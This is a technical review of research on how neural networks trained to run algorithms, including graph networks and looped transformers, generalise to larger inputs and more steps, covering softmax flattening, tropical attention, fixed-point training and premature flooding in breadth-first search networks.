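The researchers tested both remedies on the CLRS benchmark, with five training runs per algorithm and no tuning. They used Triplet-GMPNN, which was the strongest network on the benchmark at the time. The "average" column is the mean of the published scores over all 30 algorithms.

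| Version | Best on | Better than unmodified on | Average (%) | Bellman–Ford (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 11 | – | 68.0 | 98.7 ± 0.3 |
| Softmax aggregation | 8 | 15 | 67.3 | 98.8 ± 0.1 |
| Decay | 2 | 10 | 63.0 | 84.5 ± 31.5 |
| Both | 9 | 11 | 65.5 | 99.0 ± 0.4 |

None of the three modified versions had a higher average than the unmodified network. The paper reports an improvement on the majority of algorithms because one of the modified versions came first on 19 of the 30. But with three modified versions and only one unmodified, a modified version would come first about 22 times by chance if all four were equally good.

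The Bellman–Ford result for decay alone is probably due to one failed run. Four runs at about 98.6% and one at about 28% would give this average and spread. In a separate test with three runs, a decay of 0.9 scored 98.8% on the same task. The largest gain was on Floyd–Warshall, where the score rose from 9% to 19% with decay, 26% with softmax and 33% with both. All of these scores are below the 49% that Ibarz and colleagues had reported for the unmodified network.

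The benchmark was also a poor test of decay, because Triplet-GMPNN did not have the fault that decay was meant to fix. It was over 97% accurate on Bellman–Ford and handled large distances without any changes. In a simpler analysis of predicted distances, decay left the fault in place and made it more abrupt. Predictions were nearly all right below a distance of 1 and nearly all wrong above 1.2. Mirjanić and colleagues point out that with such a clear boundary, a user at least knows which answers to trust.

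### Softmax aggregation for similar routes

The proposal for similar routes starts from how a maximum learns. Training adjusts a network by following gradients, and a maximum passes the gradient only to the largest message. If two messages are nearly equal and the network picks the wrong one, training gets no direct information about the other. Softmax aggregation lets all messages contribute:

$$z = \sum_j \frac{e^{m_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{m_k/T}}\, m_j$$

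Here m_j is one entry of the message from neighbour j, and T is the temperature. As T approaches 0 the result approaches the maximum, and for very large T it approaches the mean. Mirjanić and colleagues used T = 0.01. At this temperature, entries of 1.00 and 0.99 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but with entries of 1.00 and 0.90, the larger gets a weight of more than 0.9999. The average therefore differs noticeably from the maximum only when the largest entries are close in value.

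Accuracy on the sparse graphs was 96.5% with softmax aggregation and 87% with the maximum. Softmax aggregation, a remedy for similar routes, thus seems to have helped more with long distances than decay did. The paper does not explain why. On Triplet-GMPNN, Bellman–Ford scores were between 98.0% and 98.8% at temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the choice of temperature hardly mattered there.

### Why softmax weights flatten

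Pascanu and Veličković later helped to prove a general limit on softmax weights. In the earlier example, one item has a score 5 higher than all the others. With T = 1, its weight among n items is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + (n-1)}.$$

Since e⁵ is about 148, the weight falls from 0.91 among 16 items to 0.13 among 1,024. The leading item is still ahead by 5, but the small weights of the other items now add up to 0.87. To keep a weight of 0.91 among 1,024 items, the lead would have to grow from 5 to about 9.2.

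In softmax aggregation this causes only a limited error, because the numbers that determine the weights are also the numbers being averaged. The result falls short of the true maximum by at most T log n. With 1,024 messages, that limit is 0.07 at T = 0.01 and 6.9 at T = 1. Even small errors can add up over a long route.

Attention has no such protection, because it computes an item's score separately from the content that the score selects. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that flattening is unavoidable when scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ and the temperature is θ, the weight α of any item satisfies

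$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le \alpha \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

For the upper bound, the numerator of an item's weight is at most the exponential of the highest score, and the denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least the exponential of the lowest score. Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Their main theorem shows that the scores in a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, have fixed bounds. The inputs come from a finite vocabulary, so they lie in a bounded region. Each feed-forward layer is continuous and maps a closed, bounded region to another, and each attention layer takes weighted averages, which cannot leave the region. After any fixed number of layers, the scores therefore stay within bounds that don't depend on the input's length. Every attention head that attends to the whole input must then flatten once the input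 is long enough.

Flattening also forces wrong answers. Suppose a single attention head has to identify the highest item in an input with one high item and n − 1 copies of a low one. Once the high item's weight is too small for the computer's number format, the output is the same as for an input with only low items, so the network must be wrong on one of the two. With a spread of 5 and 32-bit numbers, the proof guarantees an error only beyond a billion items, but in practice errors start much earlier. Spreads in trained models are small too. In Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.7 on a text of about 4,000 tokens. At that spread, a single token can receive at most about 7% of a head's attention.

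The theorem applies less directly to networks that run graph algorithms. If a node receives messages only from its neighbours, flattening depends on the node's degree, not on the size of the graph. A shared processor also runs more steps on larger graphs, so its scores may grow with size instead of staying within fixed bounds.

### Lowering the temperature

To measure the effect, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to predict the class of the highest-priority item in a set of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network's accuracy was 23% on sets of 4,096 items and close to chance on sets of 16,384.

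Lowering the temperature makes the weights sharper. Halving it doubles every lead, so the item that leads by 5 now leads by 10, and its weight among 1,024 items rises from 0.13 to 0.96. Adaptive temperature measures how spread out the weights are and lowers the temperature when they are too even, using a formula fitted to examples in which the right item had not received the highest score. The method needs no retraining in this experiment. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

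| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6 | 94.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

The gains on larger sets are statistically significant but small. Veličković and colleagues got larger gains when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on the text version of the CLRS benchmark, using adaptive temperature during training. Accuracy improved on nearly all of the 30 algorithms. They still call the method ad hoc because it delays flattening but remains subject to the theorem.

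A temperature of zero would remove flattening because all the weight would go to the item with the highest score, but that item may be the wrong one. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained the same kind of network and then set its temperature to zero, and it was right on only 36.3% of sets with 4,096 items. The learned scores contained small errors that depended on an item's class and were equivalent to between 0.002 and 0.006 in priority. Among 16 items, the two highest priorities differ by 0.06 on average, so training never exposed these errors. Among 4,096 items, the average gap is 0.0002, and the errors determine which item scores highest.

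Flattening was the main problem in another network in the same paper. That network compared priorities directly, counted how many others beat each item, and trained with a soft version of the count. Its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. With the same weights and a temperature of zero, it was right at least 99.96% of the time. Low accuracy on a large input can therefore come from softmax flattening good scores or from scores that are wrong to begin with, and lowering the temperature helps only with the flattening.

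### Weights of exactly zero

Another approach gives irrelevant items no weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) replaces softmax with entmax, which subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets everything below it to zero. In the version the paper uses, an item that scores at least 2 higher than every other gets a weight of 1. The item that leads by 5 therefore keeps its full weight whether there are 16, 1,024 or a million items.

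On its own, entmax was not reliably better than softmax. When networks had to copy a sequence eight times longer than those in training, softmax was right 99.9% of the time and entmax 28.5%. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore added a learned scaling of the scores that depends on the input's length. With this scaling, accuracy at finding the highest of 4,096 items was above 60%. On a task that required looking up stored values, accuracy was 95.3% at 1,024 times the training length, compared with 3.0% for softmax. Every method they tested scored 0% on sorting at eight times the training length.

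Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, leave the attention weights unchanged and normalise the output. In the simple networks they analyse, every item gets equal weight, and the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Normalising the output restores its size, and in their experiments this helped on longer inputs. It cannot remove the contributions of irrelevant items already mixed into the average.

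### Tropical Attention

Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, replace the weighted average with a maximum. The name comes from tropical algebra, in which the maximum plays the role of addition and ordinary addition the role of multiplication. Item i receives

$$c_i = \max_j \big(S_{ij} + v_j\big),$$

where v_j is the content of item j and S_ij is the score. Apart from the signs, this has the same form as a step of Bellman–Ford, with scores in place of edge weights. Adding more items cannot dilute the largest term.

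The score measures how far apart two vectors q and k are:

$$S = -\Big(\max_t (q_t - k_t) - \min_t (q_t - k_t)\Big)$$

Adding the same number to every entry of q or k leaves S unchanged. The layer takes logarithms of its inputs, which turns multiplication by a factor into addition of a constant, and applies the exponential at the end. Apart from any constants in the surrounding layers, the result is homogeneous, like the networks of Tang and colleagues. The design therefore addresses magnitude as well as flattening.

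Hashemi and colleagues prove that a network of T such layers can perform T steps of a Bellman-type recursion on a graph without cycles. The construction needs one attention head per node, so the network must grow with the graph. Their experiments used a single layer with two heads, so the theorem cannot explain the results.

The networks trained on inputs of 8 items. The length test used 64 items, or 16 nodes for the two graph tasks. The magnitude test kept the length at 8 but used larger values. For example, the edge weights for Floyd–Warshall were between 1 and 15 in training and between 16 and 30 in the magnitude test. The table shows five of the eleven tasks. Floyd–Warshall and Knapsack (finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) have squared errors, where lower is better. The other three have F1 scores in percent, where higher is better.

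| Task | Length: softmax | Length: adaptive | Length: tropical | Magnitude: softmax | Magnitude: adaptive | Magnitude: tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd–Warshall | 37.6 | 38.1 | 20.1 | 81.4 | 58.2 | 59.4 |
| Knapsack | 41 | 37 | 24 | 32 | 45 | 23 |
| Quickselect | 3 | 17 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Convex hull | 45 | 49 | 95 | 21 | 21 | 34 |
| 3SUM | 81 | 80 | 82 | 28 | 30 | 25 |

Tropical Attention had the best result on all eleven tasks in the length test and on eight in the magnitude test. Some margins are tiny, and the published results do not include the variation between training runs. Shortest paths remained difficult. Tropical Attention's squared error of 20.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5, on graphs whose edge weights are at most 15. On larger weights, adaptive temperature did slightly better.

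In *On the Representational Geometry of Dynamic Programs*, Lim and Yoshida (2026) call Tropical Attention a conspicuous exception to the usual failure on longer inputs, but they also prove that tropical structure alone cannot guarantee success. In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest sum of any subset of three numbers. A second version excludes the subset containing all three. If the numbers are all −1, the answer is −3 in the first version and −2 in the second. Removing a number, by setting it to 0 or to infinity, turns both versions into the same problem with two numbers, so a learner cannot tell from these smaller instances which version it faces.

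Computing the maximum also takes a lot of memory. *Phylogenetic Tree Inference with Tropical Axial Attention* (2026) applies the method to evolutionary trees, and its implementation stores very large intermediate arrays before taking maxima and minima. The model performed well on data unlike its training data but was not the best on every measure.

### A map 63 roads deep

Mohsenvand also tested the long-distance failure directly, using Bellman–Ford networks that keep a state for every pair of nodes. The test map has 250 towns, every road has weight 0.5, and the farthest town is 63 roads from the source. No training graph was more than 15 roads deep.

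One kind of network carried real numbers from step to step. After 71 steps, its three training runs had found the right predecessor for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. Of the 168 towns at least 40 roads from the source, two runs got none right and the third got 72. All the errors were on towns at least 27 roads away. The design was otherwise strong, averaging 97.0% over the 30 CLRS algorithms without hints, compared with 76% for Triplet-GMPNN in 2022.

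The other kind of network rebuilt its state at every step from the input and the results of yes-or-no comparisons. It found all 250 predecessors in all three runs. But a fixed rule added up the road lengths and kept the smallest sum, so the network did not have to learn either operation. Mohsenvand therefore treats such scores as a ceiling and reports them separately from the learned ones.

The test also changes several things at once, because a more distant town on this map has a larger distance value, a route with more roads, and more steps before any information reaches it. Shrinking the road weights, as Mirjanić and colleagues did, would show how many of the errors come from the size of the numbers and how many from the number of steps.

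## Running a learned update for more steps than it was trained on

Tasks with yes-or-no answers on simple graphs come closer to isolating the effect of the number of steps than Mohsenvand's map does. On a path, no node has more than two neighbours, and an output of 0 or 1 doesn't grow with the graph. If a network succeeds on paths of 10 nodes and fails on paths of 100, the likely cause is the larger number of steps.

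Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, identified three techniques that help a shared processor extrapolate: skip connections, state regularisation and edge convolutions. In general form, a network with all three has the update and training loss

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = U\Big(h_i^{(t)},\ x_i,\ \bigoplus_{j \in N(i)} M\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}\big)\Big), \qquad \text{loss} = \text{task error} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \|h_i^{(t)}\|^2.$$

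The skip connection gives the update the node's original input, x_i, at every step. Without it, the hidden state has to preserve the input for the whole run. State regularisation, the second part of the loss, penalises large hidden states. It acts only during training, so it discourages growth over short runs but does not rule it out over long ones. The edge convolution computes each message from the states at both ends of an edge, so the message a node receives can depend on its own state.

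### From 10 nodes to 100

*Flood and Echo Net* (Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) tested this network, RecGNN, on three tasks that require a yes-or-no prediction for each node. In the prefix-sum task, every node on a path holds a bit, and the network must predict whether the number of 1s up to that node is odd. In the distance task, it must predict whether the node's distance from a marked node is odd. In the path task, the graph is a tree, and the network must predict whether the node lies between two marked nodes.

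All networks were trained on 10-node graphs. RecGNN and PGN ran for 1.2 steps per node, which is 12 steps in training and 120 on 100-node graphs. GIN always ran for five steps because it became unstable with more. The table gives accuracy on the 100-node graphs, with the percentage of correct nodes before the slash and the percentage of fully correct graphs after it.

| Network | Prefix sum | Distance | Path |
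|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, 5 steps | 53 / 0 | 91 / 4 | 70 / 0 |
| PGN | 52 / 0 | 89 / 1 | 77 / 0 |
| RecGNN | 93 / 66 | 99 / 93 | 95 / 45 |
| Flood and Echo, random origin | 100 / 99 | 97 / 77 | 82 / 1 |
| Flood and Echo, marked origin | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |

GIN takes too few steps to pass information as far across the graph as these tasks require. PGN takes enough steps, as many as RecGNN, but it did no better than GIN on prefix sums. Enough steps are therefore necessary but not sufficient. PGN and RecGNN differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much each of the three techniques contributes.

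RecGNN's errors on prefix sums were clustered. It got 66% of graphs fully correct, but if the same rate of errors had been scattered, fewer than one graph in a thousand would have been fully correct. One reason for the clustering is that a single mistake reverses the running answer for every later node. Another is that results varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points in the share of fully correct graphs.

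### Messages that travel in waves

Mathys and colleagues also proposed a different message schedule, whose results are in the table's last two rows. In an ordinary GNN, every node messages all its neighbours at every step. Their Flood and Echo network starts from one node, the origin, and groups the others by their distance from it. In the flooding phase, the origin updates its neighbours, they update the nodes at distance 2, and so on to the edge of the graph. The echo phase then updates the groups in reverse order. Nodes at the same distance can also exchange messages along the way.

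A path of 100 nodes has 99 edges, so RecGNN sends 23,760 messages over 120 steps, counting both directions. One flood and echo sends 198 messages, and the tests used two, for a total of 396. With flood and echo, each node updates only a few times regardless of the graph's size, so a single node's state has less opportunity to drift. But a message to the far end still passes through 99 applications of a learned update, and errors can build up along the way.

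With a marked node as the origin, the network generalised well even to paths of 1,000 nodes. On the SALSA-CLRS benchmark, it completely solved nearly all 160-node BFS graphs, compared with 55% for PGN. On Dijkstra's algorithm, a single flood and echo was right for only 60% of nodes in 1,600-node graphs, compared with 92% for PGN, although further rounds improved the network's scores.

Part of the success on BFS comes from the schedule. Before the network runs, an ordinary program calculates each node's distance from the node where flooding starts. During flooding, a node receives messages from neighbours one edge closer to the source, and any of these is a valid predecessor in a breadth-first search. The schedule also helps on the distance task, because the wave number already contains the answer. When flooding started from a random node instead of the source, the share of fully correct graphs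 fell from 99% to 77% on the distance task and from 100% to 1% on the path task.

### When extra steps make answers worse

A network that keeps the ordinary schedule has to run longer on larger graphs, and this can work. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks trained on prefix sums of 32-bit strings became much more accurate on 40-bit strings when they ran for more iterations than in training. Much larger networks without a shared block failed on the longer strings.

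Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that accuracy stops improving and eventually collapses as the iterations continue, even after the network has reached the right answer. They called this overthinking and proposed two remedies.

One is to feed the input back in at every iteration, as RecGNN's skip connections do. The other remedy, the progressive loss, changes what counts as a starting point. Training picks two random numbers, n and k, with a total no larger than the usual number of iterations. The network runs for n iterations, and training treats the resulting state as given, so no gradient passes back through those iterations. The network must then reach the right answer in k more. The full loss is

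$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{progressive}},$$

where L_full comes from an ordinary run and α sets the balance. The network can't rely on knowing how many iterations have passed, because the same state may be followed by two iterations or twenty. It has to learn an update that improves any partly finished answer. With both remedies, Bansal and colleagues' networks solved much larger problems than those in training without overthinking. But the partly finished states still come from runs of ordinary length, so the loss places no direct constraint on states that appear only much later. (The next section covers tests on breadth-first search.)

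*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for feeding the input back in. Its networks received the input once per step and again just before each update. Without the second copy, training produced an update that returned its state unchanged, and the network solved no problems.

### Reaching the same answer from any starting state

Many algorithms end at a fixed point, a state that another step leaves unchanged. Bellman–Ford reaches one on the five-node graph after four steps. If a learned update has the right fixed point and always moves towards it, extra steps are harmless.

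Whether the starting state matters depends on how the update treats old values. The usual Bellman–Ford step keeps a node's old distance unless it finds a smaller one. If all the distances start at 0 instead of infinity, they never change, because every real route is longer than 0. The step can recover from distances that are too small if it instead holds the source at 0 and gives every other node the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the connecting weight, ignoring the node's own old distance. Starting from all zeros, the values at a, b, c and d are then 1, 1, 1 and 3 after one step, 2, 1, 2 and 4 after two, and 3, 1, 4 and 7 after five. These last values are the correct distances, and they no longer change.

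Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this property path independence, meaning that a network reaches the same final state wherever it starts. They found that more path-independent networks did better on problems harder than those in training. This generalisation improved when they changed training to encourage path independence and worsened when they changed training to discourage it, so the relationship is more than a correlation. Path independence also required shared weights and repeated access to the input. This fits the example, where the modified step works only because the source and the edge weights are available at every step.

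Georgiev and colleagues replaced the sequence of steps with a numerical solver that finds a state h satisfying h = F(h, x), where F is the processor and x is the input. They showed that networks can be trained this way on algorithms from the CLRS benchmark. If the solver converges, the output satisfies the equation. But the equation can have several solutions, as it does when F is the usual Bellman–Ford step, and the one the solver finds may still depend on where it starts.

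A gentler method, used by Viakhirev and colleagues, is to add the size of the last update to the loss as a penalty, which encourages the network to make its final state a fixed point. On Sudoku puzzles with more empty cells than in training, their network solved 19% when run for as many steps as in training and 34% when run for more. Without the penalty, the states drifted and the network solved only 3% of these puzzles.

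They also prove when it is safe to stop. Suppose the state moves by 0.1 in the next step and each later movement is half the one before, so the remaining movement adds up to 0.2. If the decoded answer would change only at states more than 0.2 away, it cannot change again. This does not show that the answer is right. A version of the network without structured messages between related cells settled most strongly but solved no puzzles.

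The same study tested depth and size separately on the task of finding which nodes of a graph a search can reach. When graphs stayed at 16 nodes but the search went deeper than in training, networks that settled solved 92% of cases. When the graphs grew instead, networks that had mastered the training sizes failed completely. Stable updates therefore solve only part of the problem of larger graphs. *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) also holds size fixed, testing shortest paths on graphs of 300 to 350 nodes. Training covers distances up to 21 edges and testing covers distances up to 40, but the longer distances also require the network to output larger numbers.

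### How far a node needs to see

The number of steps in an algorithm can overstate how much depth a good answer needs. Wang and colleagues define an effective dependency radius to measure the need itself. Let E_N(k) be the smallest possible mean squared error, on graphs of N nodes, for any predictor that sees only what lies within k edges of a node. The effective dependency radius for a tolerance ε is

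$$L_\varepsilon(N) = \min\{k : E_N(k) \le \varepsilon^2\}.$$

The main example is a ring of nodes, each holding an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each node has to output the sum of all numbers within 10 edges, scaled so that the output also has variance 1. That sum has 21 terms. With five rounds of message passing, a node receives information about only 11 of them. The other ten are independent of those 11, so the best estimate for each is 0, and the error is at least 10/21, or about 0.48. This bound holds for any weights, so fine-tuning a five-round network on large graphs cannot bring the error below it. If the task's range increases with the size of the ring, the minimum error approaches 1, which is the error from always outputting 0.

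A long computation can have a small effective radius. Suppose each node repeatedly takes 0.9 times the average of its neighbours' values plus 0.1 times its own input. Stopping after k steps leaves a mean squared error of at most 0.9²ᵏ, which is 0.12 after 10 steps and 0.00003 after 50. Fifty steps are enough even on a ring of a million nodes, where the full computation runs for thousands of steps. Distances from a marked source are different, because a node's distance can't be determined from a neighbourhood that doesn't contain the source. Their effective radius on a ring therefore grows in proportion to the diameter.

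### How update errors accumulate

More steps lower the floor, but each step of a learned update also adds some error. Suppose the true update is contractive, which means that it brings any two states closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most ρ < 1. If each learned step differs from the true one by at most ε, the state's error after K steps satisfies

$$e_K \le \rho^K e_0 + \frac{1-\rho^K}{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon.$$

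Each step shrinks the existing error by the factor ρ and adds at most ε. With ρ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and no initial error, the error bound is 0.065 after 10 steps and never exceeds 0.1. This holds only if the learned step stays this accurate on the states the network actually reaches, which low error over short runs doesn't guarantee.

Bellman–Ford is not contractive. If the distances far from the source are all 0.1 too large, one correct step leaves most of them 0.1 too large. An error of 0.01 per step can therefore add up to 10 over a thousand steps, so Wang and colleagues' bound doesn't cover shortest paths, the task that much of this field studies.

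A contractive update shrinks distant information by the same factor as old errors, so each extra step contributes less while still adding its own error. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason the best number of steps eventually levelled off on their longest task.

### A small controller around a frozen processor

Wang and colleagues also tried to correct a learned update without retraining it. In their method, Loop-Freeze-Steer, the encoder and processor stay fixed, and a small network, the controller, adjusts the hidden states before each step:

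$$\tilde h_k = C\big(h_k,\ \text{graph size},\ k\big), \qquad h_{k+1} = U(\tilde h_k).$$

The controller C can rescale and shift the entries of the state. It initially leaves the state unchanged, so the method starts with the original network's performance. Only the controller and the decoder are trained, using labelled graphs somewhat larger than those in the original training.

In the synthetic tests, the adjustment used graphs of 350 to 700 nodes, between the training and test sizes. When the original training had used only final answers, a method that gained little from extra depth, steering had up to 22% less error than fine-tuning the whole network. This advantage appeared on the two kinds of task whose range grew fastest, once the test graphs were about ten times larger than those used for adjustment. When the original training had used intermediate results, fine-tuning had less error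 in every test.

Steering was more robust than fine-tuning when the adjustment data were misleading. After adjustment on graphs with the wrong structure, steering did better in every run, by up to a factor of 2.4, probably because a small controller can do less damage to a good update.

The practical test was chip placement, where a network predicts the position of each component of a circuit. The original training used circuits of at most 500 components, and the largest test circuits had 2,400 to 2,800. The error was 7.54 for a fine-tuned network of fixed depth, 5.30 for a fine-tuned looped network and 5.61 for a steered one, with only 2.9% as many trained parameters. The looped networks applied their processor only twice in these tests, so the results support reusing and steering a processor but don't show that it can run for many steps.

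### Too few loops and too many

An update can also fail over long runs even when training has found the best possible weights. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a transformer simple enough to analyse exactly. Its task is to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

The network's state is a table with a row and a column for every node. It starts as the matrix P of a random walk, in which entry (i, j) is the probability that a walker at node i is at node j after one step. Each loop combines three copies of the state, which triples the number of steps in the walk. After t loops, the state is

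$$H_t = E + c_t\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big), \qquad c_t = \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2},$$

where every entry of E is 1/N and γ depends on the learned weights. With γ = 1, the state would be exactly the walk after 3ᵗ steps. A long walk spreads evenly over the nodes connected to its start and never reaches the others, so it reveals which nodes belong together.

Training usually ends with γ slightly below 1. After the training number of loops, the walk has not quite spread evenly, and the network can reduce its squared error by mixing in a little of E. The table E has the same entry for every pair of nodes, so it contains no information about the graph. Mixing it in is harmless at the training depth, but E's share grows with every further loop.

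In one experiment, the network was trained with three loops on graphs of eight separate four-node paths, then tested on graphs of two separate 16-node paths. With six loops, it classified every pair correctly. With too few, it missed connections within a path, and with too many, it predicted connections between the two paths. For these training graphs, the formulas give a c_t of 0.9998 after three loops, 0.994 after six and 0.22 after eleven. With a decision threshold of 1/2, the idealised network would classify every pair as connected after eleven loops.

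Using more loops in training widens the range of loop counts that work, because the walk is then closer to finished and γ is closer to 1, but it can slow training. The analysis also shows how to choose the number of test loops from the training distribution alone, with a guarantee for graphs up to a certain difficulty. The guarantee depends on the network being simple, with no softmax, residual connection or feed-forward layer.

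### Is growth of the hidden state the cause?

A network can fail after too many loops even when the values in its state cannot grow. This happens in the connectivity network, which normalises each row of its state to sum to 1. Looped language models apply the same stack of layers several times before predicting each word, and two studies of them reach different conclusions about whether growth is the usual cause of this kind of failure.

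Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, blame growth for one of two kinds of failure. They trained single transformer blocks to add four-digit numbers in four loops and compared places where the block can normalise its state. In the pre-norm arrangement, each loop computes

$$x' = x + f(\text{Norm}(x)).$$

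This is a residual update. These models stayed accurate for a while beyond four loops, then failed as their states moved further and further from those seen in training. The paper describes the states' growth as exponential in one place and linear in another, but this formula allows at most linear growth, because f always receives a normalised input and can add only a limited amount per loop.

The models that normalised after the addition had bounded states but lost accuracy even sooner. Another experiment also counts against state growth as a full explanation. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, some pre-norm models stayed accurate far beyond the training range, although their states continued to drift.

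The proposed remedy, STARS, combines random loop counts during training with a penalty on the spectral radius of the update. Over many steps, small disturbances to a state die out if this radius is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. The penalty therefore concerns the stability of the state more than its size. On addition, STARS kept accuracy at 100% for every number of loops tested, in a model whose normalisation already bounded the states. It also reduced the accuracy lost with extra loops when Ouro-1.4B, a released looped language model, solved school mathematics problems. Between four loops and eight, accuracy fell from 80% to 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and from 82% to 74% with STARS.

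*Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, tested the growth explanation more directly. The researchers removed the normalisation between loops in released Ouro models but left the final layers that read the answer unchanged. The task was to evaluate small logical circuits, where guessing gives 50%. At four loops, the larger model, Ouro-2.6B, fell from 64% to 0%, which is below chance because it no longer answered with a valid symbol. Yet the state never grew to more than about twice its length after the first loop.

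They then trained small models from scratch with four loops, half with normalisation between loops and half without, using 16 seeds for each kind. The table shows percent accuracy on circuits.

| Loops at test time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With normalisation between loops | 49.2 | 71.3 | 96.3 | 77.2 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| Without it | 79.0 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 93.2 |

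The models without normalisation extrapolated much better than the others, and their states grew more, by a factor of 4.84 compared with 1.45. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that this growth may even help. If each loop adds an update of about the same size, each update changes the state proportionally less as the state grows, so the computation settles. They did not measure the updates to check this.

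They think Ouro failed because the layers that read the state had learned to read states from one particular loop, and removing the normalisation changed those states. Removing it also lowered accuracy in the small models. Retraining only the final readout recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on circuits, and retraining the last layer of the loop as well recovered all of it. The earlier layers had evidently kept most of what the task required.

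The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, models trained with bounded states did worse beyond the training depth than models whose states could grow. The studies differ on how long models with growing states keep working, but they used different tasks and numbers of layers. Yang and colleagues used one layer per loop, while Viakhirev and colleagues used six and stopped at 32 loops, so their models might have collapsed later. The small models also ran longer on problems of the same difficulty, so this tests whether extra loops do harm, not whether they help with harder problems.

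Neither result shows that growth is harmless in a graph network. A factor of 4.84 is tiny compared with the growth that a gain of 1.05 produces over a thousand steps. The small language models also normalise the state just before reading an answer from it, so the state's length doesn't affect the readout. In a GNN that decodes a distance directly from an unnormalised state, the length can affect the answer.

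## Breadth-first search networks that mark nodes as reached too early

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained networks for breadth-first search with a GRU, which kept the hidden states bounded. Some of these networks matched every hint on the training graphs, yet on larger graphs they marked nodes as reached long before the search could get to them. The researchers call this a premature flood. In their own network, they traced it to nodes with an unusually high degree. They also found floods with a different trigger in the networks that come with the SALSA-CLRS benchmark.

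### The network and its graphs

Each node has two inputs, its degree divided by 8 and a mark that shows whether it is the source. At every step, the processor averages the neighbours' hidden states and, separately, their reached bits, combines both averages with the node's own values and updates the node's hidden state. A linear readout turns the state into a score, and the node counts as reached once the score crosses a threshold. The predicted bits feed into the next step. BFS doesn't depend on degree, so a network that had learned it perfectly would not use the degree input.

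The final answer is a parent for each node. For each node's parent, an ordinary program chooses the lowest-numbered neighbour that the network marked one step before the node itself. If the network marks every node at the right step, every parent is correct.

The 6,000 training graphs are random graphs with 4 to 16 nodes. In 99% of them, no node is more than five edges from the source, and the greatest distance in any of them is eight. The deep test graphs are the sparse mazes and the dense chains of 16-node groups described in the first section. Nodes in the chains have 15 to 18 neighbours, and in the longest chains the farthest node is up to 108 edges from the source.

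Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used the same 23 seeds for each training method, so they could compare two methods seed by seed.

### Six networks that flood

With ordinary training, all 23 networks solved every maze, including those with nodes about 400 edges from the source. On the chains, 17 networks were perfect and six flooded. These six made no errors at any step on any training graph.

On chains of 64 groups, the six networks marked nodes as reached at the right time up to a distance of 5 to 25 edges, depending on the network. Beyond that distance they marked nodes too early, and the share of all nodes marked too early ranged from 22% for the best network to 92% for the worst. The worst network was correct only up to five edges on chains of both 8 and 64 groups.

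The hints could not prevent networks from marking nodes too early, because after step five nearly every training hint shows all nodes as reached. For example, a network might mark every remaining node at step 12, whether or not the search has reached it. This rule would never cause an error in training, because no nodes remain by then.

### Resetting the state and raising the degree

The reached bits contain everything BFS needs from earlier steps, so a correct network can work without carrying its hidden state from one step to the next. The researchers set the hidden states of the trained networks to zero every four steps and kept the bits. This repaired five of the six faulty networks and harmed none of the 17 healthy ones. The sixth floods by step five, probably too soon for the reset to help. The fault therefore builds up in the hidden state over several steps.

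Depth alone does not trigger flooding. None of the six networks flooded on chains with groups of 4 or 8 nodes instead of 16, even though the farthest node was still 68 or 83 edges away on average. Those chains have average degrees of 4 and 7.5. But smaller groups also change how information spreads, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the degree input.

A more direct test kept the graph of a maze unchanged and replaced only the degree value of each node, with one equivalent to about 15. Within 150 steps, all six networks had marked 90% to 99% of the nodes too early.

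The researchers also gave every node in the chains the same artificial degree and raised it gradually. The six networks began to flood at degrees between 11 and 16, and they flooded sooner at higher degrees. In the training graphs, 99% of nodes have a degree of at most 11, and only one node out of 61,200 has a degree of 15.

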